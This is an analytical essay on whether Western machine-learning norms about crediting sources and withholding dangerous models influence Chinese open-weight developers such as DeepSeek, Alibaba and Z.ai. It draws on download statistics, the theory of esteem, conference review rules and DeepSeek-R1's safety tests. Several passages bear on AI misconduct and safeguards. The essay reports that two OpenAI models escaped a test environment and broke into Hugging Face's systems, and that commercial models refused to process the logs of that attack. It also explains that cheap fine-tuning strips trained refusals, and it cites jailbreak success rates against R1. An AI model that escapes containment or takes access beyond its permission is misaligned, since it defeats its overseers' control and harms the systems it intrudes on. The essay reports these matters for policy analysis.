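# Do Western machine-learning community norms reach Chinese and other non-Western open-weight developers?

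## Open-weight developers and the norms they are asked to follow

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for any given input. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese developers publish theirs. People now download Chinese open models more than American ones.

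The English-language research community has long rewarded some developer practices and criticized others through journals, conferences, model-hosting websites and social media. Part of that community now also demands that developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and withhold any that have them. It is far from clear that this praise and criticism has any influence on companies in Hangzhou or Beijing.

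### What a release gives away

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that companies often call a release open when they share only the weights and keep back the training data or the full code. An outsider with the weights can run, probe and retrain the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or tell from the weights what safety tests the developer ran.

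Developers also cannot recall a model once they release it, because people copy the files to their own disks and to other websites, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. A company that hosts its model can screen questions and answers, suspend an account, or withdraw the model if someone finds a flaw, because every request passes through its own computers. An open-weight developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies.

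An open-weight model comes with whatever caution its developer trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for malicious code. Anyone can remove these refusals at small cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms offer little protection either. Meta's licence for its open Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

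An incident in July 2026 showed the useful side of all this. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models. According to Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, commercial American models refused to process the logs of the attack, because the logs contained live exploit code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. An attacker with the same file would presumably have met as little resistance. (One case cannot show how much of the difference came from running the model locally. GLM's training may simply have left it readier to handle such material.)

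### The Chinese developers

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Five of these organisations come up repeatedly.

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step. The release led to a one-day loss for the chipmaker Nvidia that was the largest of any company in US stock-market history. By August 2026, DeepSeek was seeking to raise $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, as Nolan reported in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

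Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen model family. It publishes models in almost every size, whereas DeepSeek concentrates on a few very large ones. Rai (2026) reports that Alibaba had published more than 460 models by August 2026.

Z.ai, a start-up formerly named Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, moved from a mostly closed approach to open release in 2025. MiniMax made the same change. Its models have been noticed more for their quality than for how widely they are used. M2.1 had a strong launch, but within three months its downloads fell below the top-ten mark for its size class.

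Larger companies followed. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

These models are close behind the best closed ones. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), summarises a Hugging Face survey from the end of November 2026 that puts the lag at two to five months on a composite ranking. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one test of web-page design, and its list price is $4.40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. The short lag matters for safety as well as for business, because an ability that worries the testers of a closed model in spring could be in a downloadable model by the end of summer.

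### What the download figures count

Most of the published statistics come from Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a website that hosts models for download. It holds more than three million public models. In 2026 Nvidia struck a $13 billion deal to acquire it, which Fortune covered in *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026).

The most quoted figure is 41%. In August 2026, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads on the platform over the past year, more than any other country's. The figure comes from a survey that Hugging Face (2026) published five months earlier, in March, as 龙 also noted in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, published on a Chinese financial news site in July. It may not cover all models, since a similar comparison in Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), published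 in January, included only models less than a year old.

Other counts give very different shares. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports the share for popular new models, taken from the download history that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
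|---|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | All Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year before March 2026, possibly of new models only | 41% | not stated |
| The Decoder | Downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, cumulative to March 2026 | about 56% (1.15 billion) | about 35% (723 million) |

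Much of the difference between these estimates comes from which downloads the total includes. About half of all downloads in the hub's history went to models by individuals or by scattered groups with no clear home country, and including them lowers every country's share. Lambert and Brand assign models to China, the United States or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released them, which leaves fewer categories for the remaining models. China still leads the United States in every count that covers both.

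These statistics count every request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches a model every night therefore adds one download each time, while a bank that fetches it once and serves ten thousand employees from its own copy adds only one in total. Cloud companies keep their own copies too. The statistics also leave out traffic on other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and use through paid services. The phone maker Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the open-model text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, which its download count did not reflect. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that the usage data they could get correlates strongly with downloads, so the broad ranking is probably sound even where the exact figures are unreliable.

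Download figures can differ widely between sources. Rai reports more than three billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million for February, which would come to a little over 900 million over six months at the same pace. Extraordinary growth could explain the gap, but more likely the two totals include different things.

A bigger problem for assessing danger is that small models dominate the counts. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for roughly three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as the entire catalogues of six rival developers, including OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but the abilities that worry safety researchers tend to appear first in large models. Among models above 250 billion parameters,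 DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. That share is a better starting point than the 41% for judging whether restraint by a single Chinese developer would make a difference.

### Conduct and restraint

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group will behave. A reputational sanction is a loss of standing, without legal force, that others impose on someone who breaks a norm. They might criticize the person publicly, or recruits and collaborators might quietly go elsewhere.

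Research-conduct norms are expectations that developers credit their sources, respect licences, report results honestly and document their models. In November 2025, for example, the company Deep Cogito released what Hugging Face described as the leading American open-weight model, which was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3. Under these norms, Deep Cogito was obliged to acknowledge DeepSeek clearly, as a developer from any other country would have been.

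Release-restraint norms are expectations that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and delay or withhold the weights of models that fail. Under such a norm, a developer that found its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would withhold the weights, even if a competitor was about to publish a similar model. Some companies set out such rules in a frontier safety policy. A later section covers the Chinese policies, including DeepSeek's of December 2026.

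Researchers broadly agree that plagiarism and invented results are wrong, but they have never agreed to that extent on release restraint, in the West or anywhere else, and the argument predates the Chinese models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model named GPT-2 and declined to release the full version immediately, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It published larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe how the field divided over the decision. Some researchers supported it, but many prominent ones attacked it, including Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of getting publicity. The decision went against the field's established norm of openness. Researchers had already protested against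 a new journal because it charged for access, and leading conferences were pressing authors to release code and data.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the dispute to still recognisable differences of belief. People disagreed about whether the danger lay in openness, which can help criminals, or in secrecy, which can concentrate power in a few rich laboratories. They also disagreed about whether withholding research works. It achieves little if another group will publish the same thing anyway, but even a delay can give defenders time to prepare, as it does when security researchers wait for a patch before announcing a flaw. Finally, they disagreed about whether to build habits of caution early, in preparation for more dangerous systems.

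The arguments for and against withholding models have both grown stronger since GPT-2. The case for caution is far less hypothetical now that models can break into a company's servers. But when a dozen developers publish models of similar strength a few months behind the leading closed models, one developer's decision to withhold keeps much less out of circulation.

Western developers have not agreed on when to publish weights either. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding this, so a Chinese company that wanted to follow Western practice would have to choose among different approaches. Meta had released its newest Llama models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The French developer Mistral had published a scheme for moderating users' inputs but no further testing of capabilities.

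### How a sanction would have to work

Suppose a developer publishes weights without first doing the tests that more cautious researchers expect. Their disapproval can change the developer's conduct only if someone notices the breach and word of it reaches the developer's status audience. These are the people whose opinion the developer cares about, and they may be peers, recruits, users, investors or officials. They then have to think less of the developer, and that loss has to outweigh what it gains from publishing. The gain can include status, since researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to earn credibility abroad.

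Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. Write *n* for the chance that someone notices, *r* for the chance that word then reaches the right people, and *d* for the chance that those people then think less of the developer. If *L* is the resulting loss and *G* the gain from the breach, the prospect of a sanction deters a developer that weighs only these things when

*n* × *r* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

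If each of the first three steps has a 50% chance of happening, only one breach in eight leads to a loss, so the loss must be more than eight times the gain to deter a breach. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, but the example shows how a sanction can fail even if no single step is hopeless.

Community disapproval also enforces norms about credit more easily than norms about safety. A developer caught using someone else's model without credit can add the credit, correct the licence and recover some of its standing. But a developer that publishes dangerous weights cannot take them back, so disapproval protects the public from that model only if the developer expects it before release. Outsiders can detect copying by comparing the weights with the original, but they cannot tell from a model whether its developer skipped a safety test. The following sections examine each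 step in turn, starting with the people whose good opinion Chinese developers want.

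## Whose good opinion Chinese developers want

A developer's status audience includes several groups that want different things, although the inequality in the previous section treated it as a single group. A graduate in Beijing who is choosing an employer may admire a release that alarms a safety researcher in London, while a bank in Frankfurt never hears of it. Whether Western criticism changes what a Chinese developer does depends on how much the developer values Western opinion compared with everyone else's.

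### A rule for several audiences

Suppose a developer is tempted to break a norm. It keeps the norm when

Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *lᵢ* > *G* + *A*.

The sum runs over the developer's audiences, indexed by *i*. The weight *wᵢ* is the value to the developer of one unit of audience *i*'s regard. The probability *pᵢ* is the chance that someone notices the breach and word of it reaches that audience. The loss *lᵢ* is the average number of units of regard the audience would then withdraw, including cases where it withdraws none. *G* is again the gain from the breach, such as a few weeks' lead over a rival. *A* is the value of any approval the breach earns elsewhere.

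*A* differs between the two kinds of norm. It is close to zero for most research-conduct norms, because hardly anyone applauds a forged test result. But many people are glad to get a powerful model early and free, so a developer that skips the danger tests is thanked as well as blamed.

The left-hand side borrows from the theory of esteem that the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004). They argue that people can't buy another person's good opinion but still compete for it, because their performance and publicity help determine how much they get. Their companion article, *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), lists three things that strengthen the incentive: a higher chance of being observed, a larger audience, and a better audience, meaning people who pay attention, can tell good work from bad, and are esteemed themselves.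 In the rule above, the chance of observation is part of *pᵢ*, and the size and quality of the audience are part of *wᵢ*.

Their theory is about people, but a developer is a company. Its staff can still feel proud or ashamed of it, and its founder certainly can. Good opinion also brings it things it needs, such as job applicants and sales. The weights have to cover both these feelings and the practical benefits.

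This kind of sanction is easy to impose because, as Brennan and Pettit (2000) point out in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, people can punish one another merely by watching and forming a view, without anyone organising a campaign. But they also argue that esteem is largely comparative. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after their dog attracts a lot of disapproval where most owners do, but little where hardly anyone does. Similarly, a developer that publishes untested weights loses little esteem when a dozen competitors do the same. The loss *lᵢ* therefore depends on what other developers do, and a norm that few follow is hard to establish through disapproval alone.

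In the economics paper *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) analysed communities whose members keep changing partners, so that a cheat may never meet the same victim again. Cooperation can survive there if cheating one partner brings punishment from others. Kandori proved that such a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. Applying this to open-weight developers would require a label that reliably distinguished those who had tested for danger from those who had not.

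Kandori also showed that cooperation can hold in some cases when people know only their own experience. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the mechanism as contagion, in which one defection sets off a spread of uncooperative behaviour and fear of that collapse deters people from defecting. This would be a poor way to enforce restraint in releasing models, because developers who punished one reckless release with reckless releases of their own would cause the harm that the norm exists to prevent.

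### Two laboratories, with invented numbers

Two hypothetical Chinese laboratories are each about to publish a strong model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. One cares mainly about hiring Chinese graduates, while the other earns much of its income from customers abroad. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Audience | Chance of learning, *p* | Loss of regard, *l* | Weight for the home recruiter, *w* | Weight for the exporter, *w* |
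|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese recruits | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Foreign researchers | 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Foreign customers | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The expected loss is 3 + 6 + 1.6 = 10.6 for the home recruiter and 1.2 + 6 + 12.8 = 20 for the exporter. Suppose the gain *G* is 12 and the outside approval *A* is 3 for both, for a total of 15. The home recruiter publishes without testing because its expected loss is below 15, while the exporter tests first because its expected loss is higher than 15, although foreign researchers are equally angry with both.

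Small changes reverse these results. If foreign customers care half as much about testing, the exporter's expected loss falls to 13.6 and it publishes too. If untested releases become so common that every audience's disapproval halves, the exporter's loss falls to 10. The home recruiter would reverse its decision if Chinese recruits withdrew three units of regard instead of one, which would bring its total to 16.6. Foreign researchers would have to withdraw ten units instead of five to have the same effect, because disapproval at home matters more to this kind of laboratory.

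There is some evidence about the relative size of the real weights, most of it about DeepSeek.

### What Liang Wenfeng said about respect

In July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng gave an interview to Waves, part of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an annotated translation titled *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked how a company could protect its position if it gave its inventions away. Liang answered that closed models offer only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers and code, and that engineers found it rewarding when other people built on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that contributing to it earned respect and made the company more attractive.

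Liang wanted some of that respect from abroad. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from technology that Western communities had created, and that China should now contribute instead of freeriding. He thought DeepSeek's V2 model had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator.

Foreign praise also reached the company's audience at home, where a Chinese journalist used it as evidence that the company mattered. According to the introduction to the interview, the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, had used the paper's training set-up for his own models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believed DeepSeek had hired "unfathomable geniuses". The interviewer later put Clark's remark to Liang, who replied that there were no wizards,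 mostly recent graduates of top Chinese universities. The worked example leaves out this indirect effect of foreign praise. If Chinese recruits think better of a company because foreigners admire it, foreign opinion has more influence than its direct weight suggests.

This probably explains much of why Chinese laboratories write their technical reports in English. A report in English reaches foreign researchers as well as Chinese ones, who already follow the field in English. Carr could reuse DeepSeek's method because he could read about it. English publication also suits Chinese universities, which evaluate staff partly by the CCF list, the China Computer Federation's ranking of conferences and journals. None of this requires a report to discuss dangerous capabilities. Researchers can admire a paper for a cheaper way to run a model even if it doesn't address whether the model could help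 someone make a pathogen.

Liang's account warrants caution because he was speaking in public, to readers who included possible recruits. Brennan and Pettit observe that people often give less credit for a good deed when they think the doer wants applause, so a founder who wants respect has reason to play down strategy and talk about culture. Openness also has a commercial explanation. A discussion published by ChinaTalk includes the argument that the best company will never open its models, while the third or fourth might do so to gain an edge. Both explanations could be true of DeepSeek in 2024. But a Chinese laboratory that takes the lead should close its models if it publishes for competitive reasons and keep them open if it publishes for respect. Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek would stay open.

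### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Foreign opinion matters less in DeepSeek's recruitment than it would if the company hired mainly from American universities. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research publications, to look up the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers between January 2024 and February 2025. They found institutional affiliations for 201 of them. More than half of those, 111 people, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

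The same researchers' update, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The pool had grown to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before.

The true share may be higher. Zegart and Johnston list Liang himself among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but the 36Kr profile describes a career spent at home, starting with a degree from Zhejiang University. Their list of current American affiliations also includes a children's hospital and a drug company, which are odd places to find DeepSeek engineers. A catalogue that matches authors by name can easily merge two people who share a romanised Chinese name, and a merger of this kind tends to add a foreign career to someone who never had one. (Liang, for his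 part, said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. If the catalogue is even roughly right about the rest, he was exaggerating.)

The figures for the senior staff are different. Thirty-one people are authors on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with some American affiliation are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. So the people with the most say over a release may know more foreign researchers than the average employee, provided the catalogue has not confused them with other people.

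DeepSeek, then, looks more like the home recruiter than the exporter. Its staff may still care about foreign opinion, since someone who has never left Beijing can read English papers every day and care a great deal about being cited. But such a person probably lacks the informal contacts through which people often express professional disapproval, such as a former supervisor abroad who writes to ask why the company skipped a test. For that group, *pᵢ* may be low even where *wᵢ* is high.

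### What investors and customers reward

In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise money, and said the shortage of advanced chips was the company's real problem. Two years later DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. According to a Chinese report that Sinocism (2026) translated, it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of about $54 billion before the new money. Nolan's figure of $74 billion, from August, may refer to a later round. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a national AI investment fund 1 billion.

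In July, an unofficial transcript of Liang's four-hour online meeting with these investors spread on the Chinese internet. He has not confirmed it. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology businesses, published thirteen of the questions with his answers. Investors asked when models would be able to learn continually, whether China would have enough computing power, whether DeepSeek would build products for finance and law, and how it would balance research against shareholders' demands. None of the thirteen questions was about safety. Liang came closest to the subject when he called hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, a product problem that was not a priority.

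Thirteen selected questions could give a false impression of a four-hour meeting, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up. Training on Chinese chips drew the most questions. Investors could have raised safety in private, and they might have more influence over a company whose founder was less rich than Liang. He supplied about 40% of the round himself and reportedly paused a new one out of anger at the leak, so he has less reason to fear investors' disapproval.

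Customers have more influence over the company. Liang told the meeting that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, and that he hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from them in 2026. If progress stopped, he said, selling access to the models could by itself support a listed company. The paying customers are those who use the models through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run them without paying, so a foreign bank that runs its own copy makes the company better known without adding to its income.

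Paying customers are likely to press developers harder on reliability than on testing for the dangers that release-restraint norms address. They have good reason to care about faults that hurt them, such as wrong answers or leaked data, but much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same weights to plan an attack, because the harm would fall on someone else. They might still worry about being associated with a notorious supplier.

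Foreign customers also have concerns that testing cannot remove. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a 2025 post in Interconnects, a newsletter on open AI research, described many Western companies that would not use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they came from China, even when the companies would have run the weights on their own machines. They worried about the influence of Chinese values on the models' output and about hidden security flaws in the code the models write. The author thought that only releasing the training data would fully reassure them, but admitted that his evidence was hearsay. Nolan reported in 2026 that American businesses had become more willing to use Chinese models. But wherever the reluctance remains, a Chinese developer gains little from careful testing, since the customer has already refused for another reason. In the worked example,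 *lᵢ* would then be small for foreign customers, and the exporter would no longer have much reason to hold back.

### Scientists as users

Scientists who use a model in their research are a more promising audience. They publish what they used, and their choices add to a developer's standing among peers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the text of about 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software picked out possible names. Trained classifiers then removed false matches, such as "Gemini" meaning the constellation, and separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

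Dunivin focused mainly on papers that used only one family of models, because researchers who use a single family are making a real choice. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family. Chinese models made up 61% of those open-weight choices, and Qwen accounted for 83% of those Chinese models. Despite its fame, DeepSeek appeared in only 3% of single-family papers, compared with 22% for Qwen.

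Chinese institutions account for much of this. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight family in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Researchers in China chose Western open models slightly less often than other researchers did (15.0% against 18.5%), whereas a general preference for openness should have led them to choose those models more often. Dunivin concludes that the growth of open models in science does not reflect a growing commitment to open science. Price, performance, language and local support are likelier reasons, although the data cannot separate them.

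These decimals make the gap between countries look more certain than it is. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026, compared with 82% of the papers that used proprietary models over the whole period. If the missing authors differ from the rest, the estimates will be off in an unknown direction.

Foreign scientists still matter to Chinese developers. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of 2026 papers that compared several model families, nearly as many as OpenAI's GPT models at 64.6%. Researchers now treat it as a standard model to include. But inclusion depends on a model's quality and availability. If scientists choose models mainly for cost and performance, a developer can keep them as users without testing for dangers, and might even lose them by delaying a release to test.

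### From technical admiration to safety criticism

It would be convenient if a developer that wanted admiration for its engineering also had to care what the same people thought of its safety record. The theory of esteem supports this only in part. Brennan and Pettit hold that people win esteem for particular activities, and that good reputations in different activities strengthen each other. If *R(X)* and *R(Y)* are two positive reputations, they write the total as

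*R(X)* + *R(Y)* + *c* × *R(X)* × *R(Y)*,

where *c* is a positive constant. If one reputation is good and the other bad, the two simply add, without the last term.

Suppose a developer has a technical reputation of 8 and *c* is 0.1 (these numbers are also invented). A safety reputation of 2 brings its total to 8 + 2 + 1.6 = 11.6, while a safety reputation of −2 brings it to 8 − 2 = 6. A good safety record therefore helps the developer, and it helps more when people already admire the developer's engineering. A bad record subtracts only two points, so a laboratory famous for its models can be mildly notorious for its testing and still have a good reputation overall.

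The extra term also depends on the same people following both activities. Brennan and Pettit give the example of a singer who also plays golf. If few people are expert in both, skill at one adds little to the esteem that counts in the other. For model developers, the term depends on whether the people who admire a clever architecture also worry about dangerous releases.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and 59% thought institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Only 22% said researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% said they must always share a general description of their methods. A developer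 that described its methods but withheld its weights would have met the expectations of most of these researchers.

The survey is seven years old, and only 17% of the people contacted took part. It also measured general attitudes, and someone can favour more safety research while still admiring a rival's engineering without reservation. Clark's company, for example, presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, yet the 36Kr profile quoted him only on the talent of DeepSeek's staff and on how competitive Chinese models would become. Its Chinese readers learned that a prominent foreigner was impressed, but not whether he had any worries about the release.

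There is little evidence about researchers in China. So few of the survey's respondents worked there that Zhang and colleagues left them out of one comparison. They reported some results for respondents with first degrees from China, wherever they later worked. This group trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than respondents with American first degrees did. That hardly suggests hostility to Western opinion, but it doesn't show whether they would think less of an employer for publishing an untested model.

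Some people in Chinese AI do support testing. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that any AI model released in future should have to pass safety certification. He had been struck to hear that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He also thought outsiders could verify open models more easily, so he did not see certification as an argument against openness. But a senior figure who speaks publicly about safety is a poor guide to what a 25-year-old engineer thinks when choosing between jobs at DeepSeek and Alibaba. That engineer's opinion could matter more than foreign criticism to a laboratory that hires mostly within China.

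## Journals and conferences as a channel

Engineers in China may depend on the judgement of foreign researchers they have never met. Journals and conferences send each paper to other researchers in the field, who advise on whether to accept it, and Western organisations run many of the best-known AI venues. These venues' decisions affect careers in China through the CCF list, in which the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional body for computing, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. A conference can therefore deny an author credit at home by rejecting a paper, which a critic on social media cannot do.

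Journals and conferences can only spread norms to people who want to publish in them. Many university researchers have little choice but to publish there, but a company can post a technical report on its own website, and people will read it if the model is good enough.

### What a venue can demand

The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, requires every author to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. But the organisers tell reviewers that answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors deserve credit for being frank about its limitations. So an author could probably admit to having done no safety tests and still get the paper accepted.

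The conference also has a code of ethics, which includes a clause on releasing models. It recommends that authors release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. An open-weight developer can hardly comply, because it can ask people to tick a box before downloading but can't control what they do with the file or whom they give it to. The same list of measures encourages authors to make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine them, and a developer that publishes everything could cite that instead. NeurIPS presents the whole list as proposals.

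A reviewer who suspects a breach of the code can flag the paper for an ethics committee, which can comment on it but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the conference's programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is. They can also revoke a publication, inform the author's employer and pass names to other conferences. According to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025), the conference had 641 ethics reviewers and almost 22,000 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions that year. The ethics reviewers handle only flagged papers, so their workload may be manageable, but a technical reviewer usually has to spot the problem first.

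The ordinary rules of peer review make it a poor way to punish a developer. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers and tells reviewers not to look for a public version of the paper. This protects unknown authors from prejudice, but reviewers aren't supposed to know which company they are judging, so they cannot hold its safety record against it. Reviewers must also keep submissions confidential, so one who read about a dangerous model could alert the organisers but not the public.

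Conference review can also come too late to influence a release, because NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online and a developer can publish the weights long before anyone reviews the paper. The conference calendar myhuiban lists a submission deadline of 4 May 2026 and a notification date of 24 September. A developer that held its weights from submission to notification would wait more than four and a half months, close to the upper end of the two to five months by which Chinese open models trail the best closed ones.

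A small calculation shows which demands a venue can make stick. Suppose that refusing a demand means certain rejection, while meeting it gives the paper a chance *a* of acceptance. If publication is worth *V* to the developer and meeting the demand costs *c*, the developer complies when

*a* × *V* > *c*.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, an acceptance rate (*a*) of about 0.25. If a developer values publication at 40 (an invented figure), it values that chance of publication at 10. It would then accept a loss of 2 to write a safety appendix, but not a loss of 30 to postpone a release.

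NeurIPS enforces rules when it can detect violations. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of those submitted, without full review for breaking its policy on AI-written text. It asked for proof that humans had done substantial work on another 123. The organisers identified these papers with a commercial detector. They have no comparable way to detect that a developer never tested a model for dangers.

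### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

The peer review of DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a foreign venue changing what a Chinese developer disclosed. The company published the weights in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* eight months later, on 17 September, too late for a referee to influence the release.

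According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. Much of this material is in a long supplement, which includes an eleven-page safety report.

DeepSeek did some of its safety work after it released R1 in January 2025. It copied several comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April, and one of the rival models it tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before January without publishing them, but these comparisons cannot have informed its decision to release R1.

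#### Contamination and distillation

The supplement discusses contamination at some length. Contamination happens when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it, so the model can score well by remembering answers. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or word-like units with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that the filter would miss paraphrased questions, and that tests published before 2024 might therefore be contaminated.

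DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, whose questions came out after the model's training. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 edition. OpenAI's o1 scored 80% on the 2025 edition and 79.2% on the 2024 one. Two exams of fifteen questions each provide limited evidence, and one may have been harder than the other. Still, R1's score would probably have fallen further if it had mostly been repeating memorized answers.

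Distillation was more contentious, because critics had accused DeepSeek of training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's. DeepSeek replied that it had trained V3-Base, the model on which R1 is built, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

DeepSeek backed this up with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024. The model could not have been trained on reasoning from OpenAI's o1, the first model of its kind, because o1 was not released until that September. DeepSeek trained the Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

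The experiment makes DeepSeek's account more plausible, since it shows that a model can learn to reason better without copying o1, but it can't show what went into R1. The news site tech360.tv reported that the paper "refuted" the accusations, which is too strong. DeepSeek denied them and gave supporting evidence, but nobody outside the company can check the denial fully without the training data. The disclosure has still been useful. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the supplement's passage on web pages and OpenAI answers in its entry on training data.

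#### What the safety tests found

DeepSeek trained R1 to be cautious and also runs a filter on its official service. People who download R1 get the model with its trained caution but not the filter. The filter compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords, sends suspicious conversations to the V3 model for review, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds that it breaks one of eleven rules.

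DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on 28 topics, half in Chinese and half in English, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. On a sample, GPT-4o agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks (instructions designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
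|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without the filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
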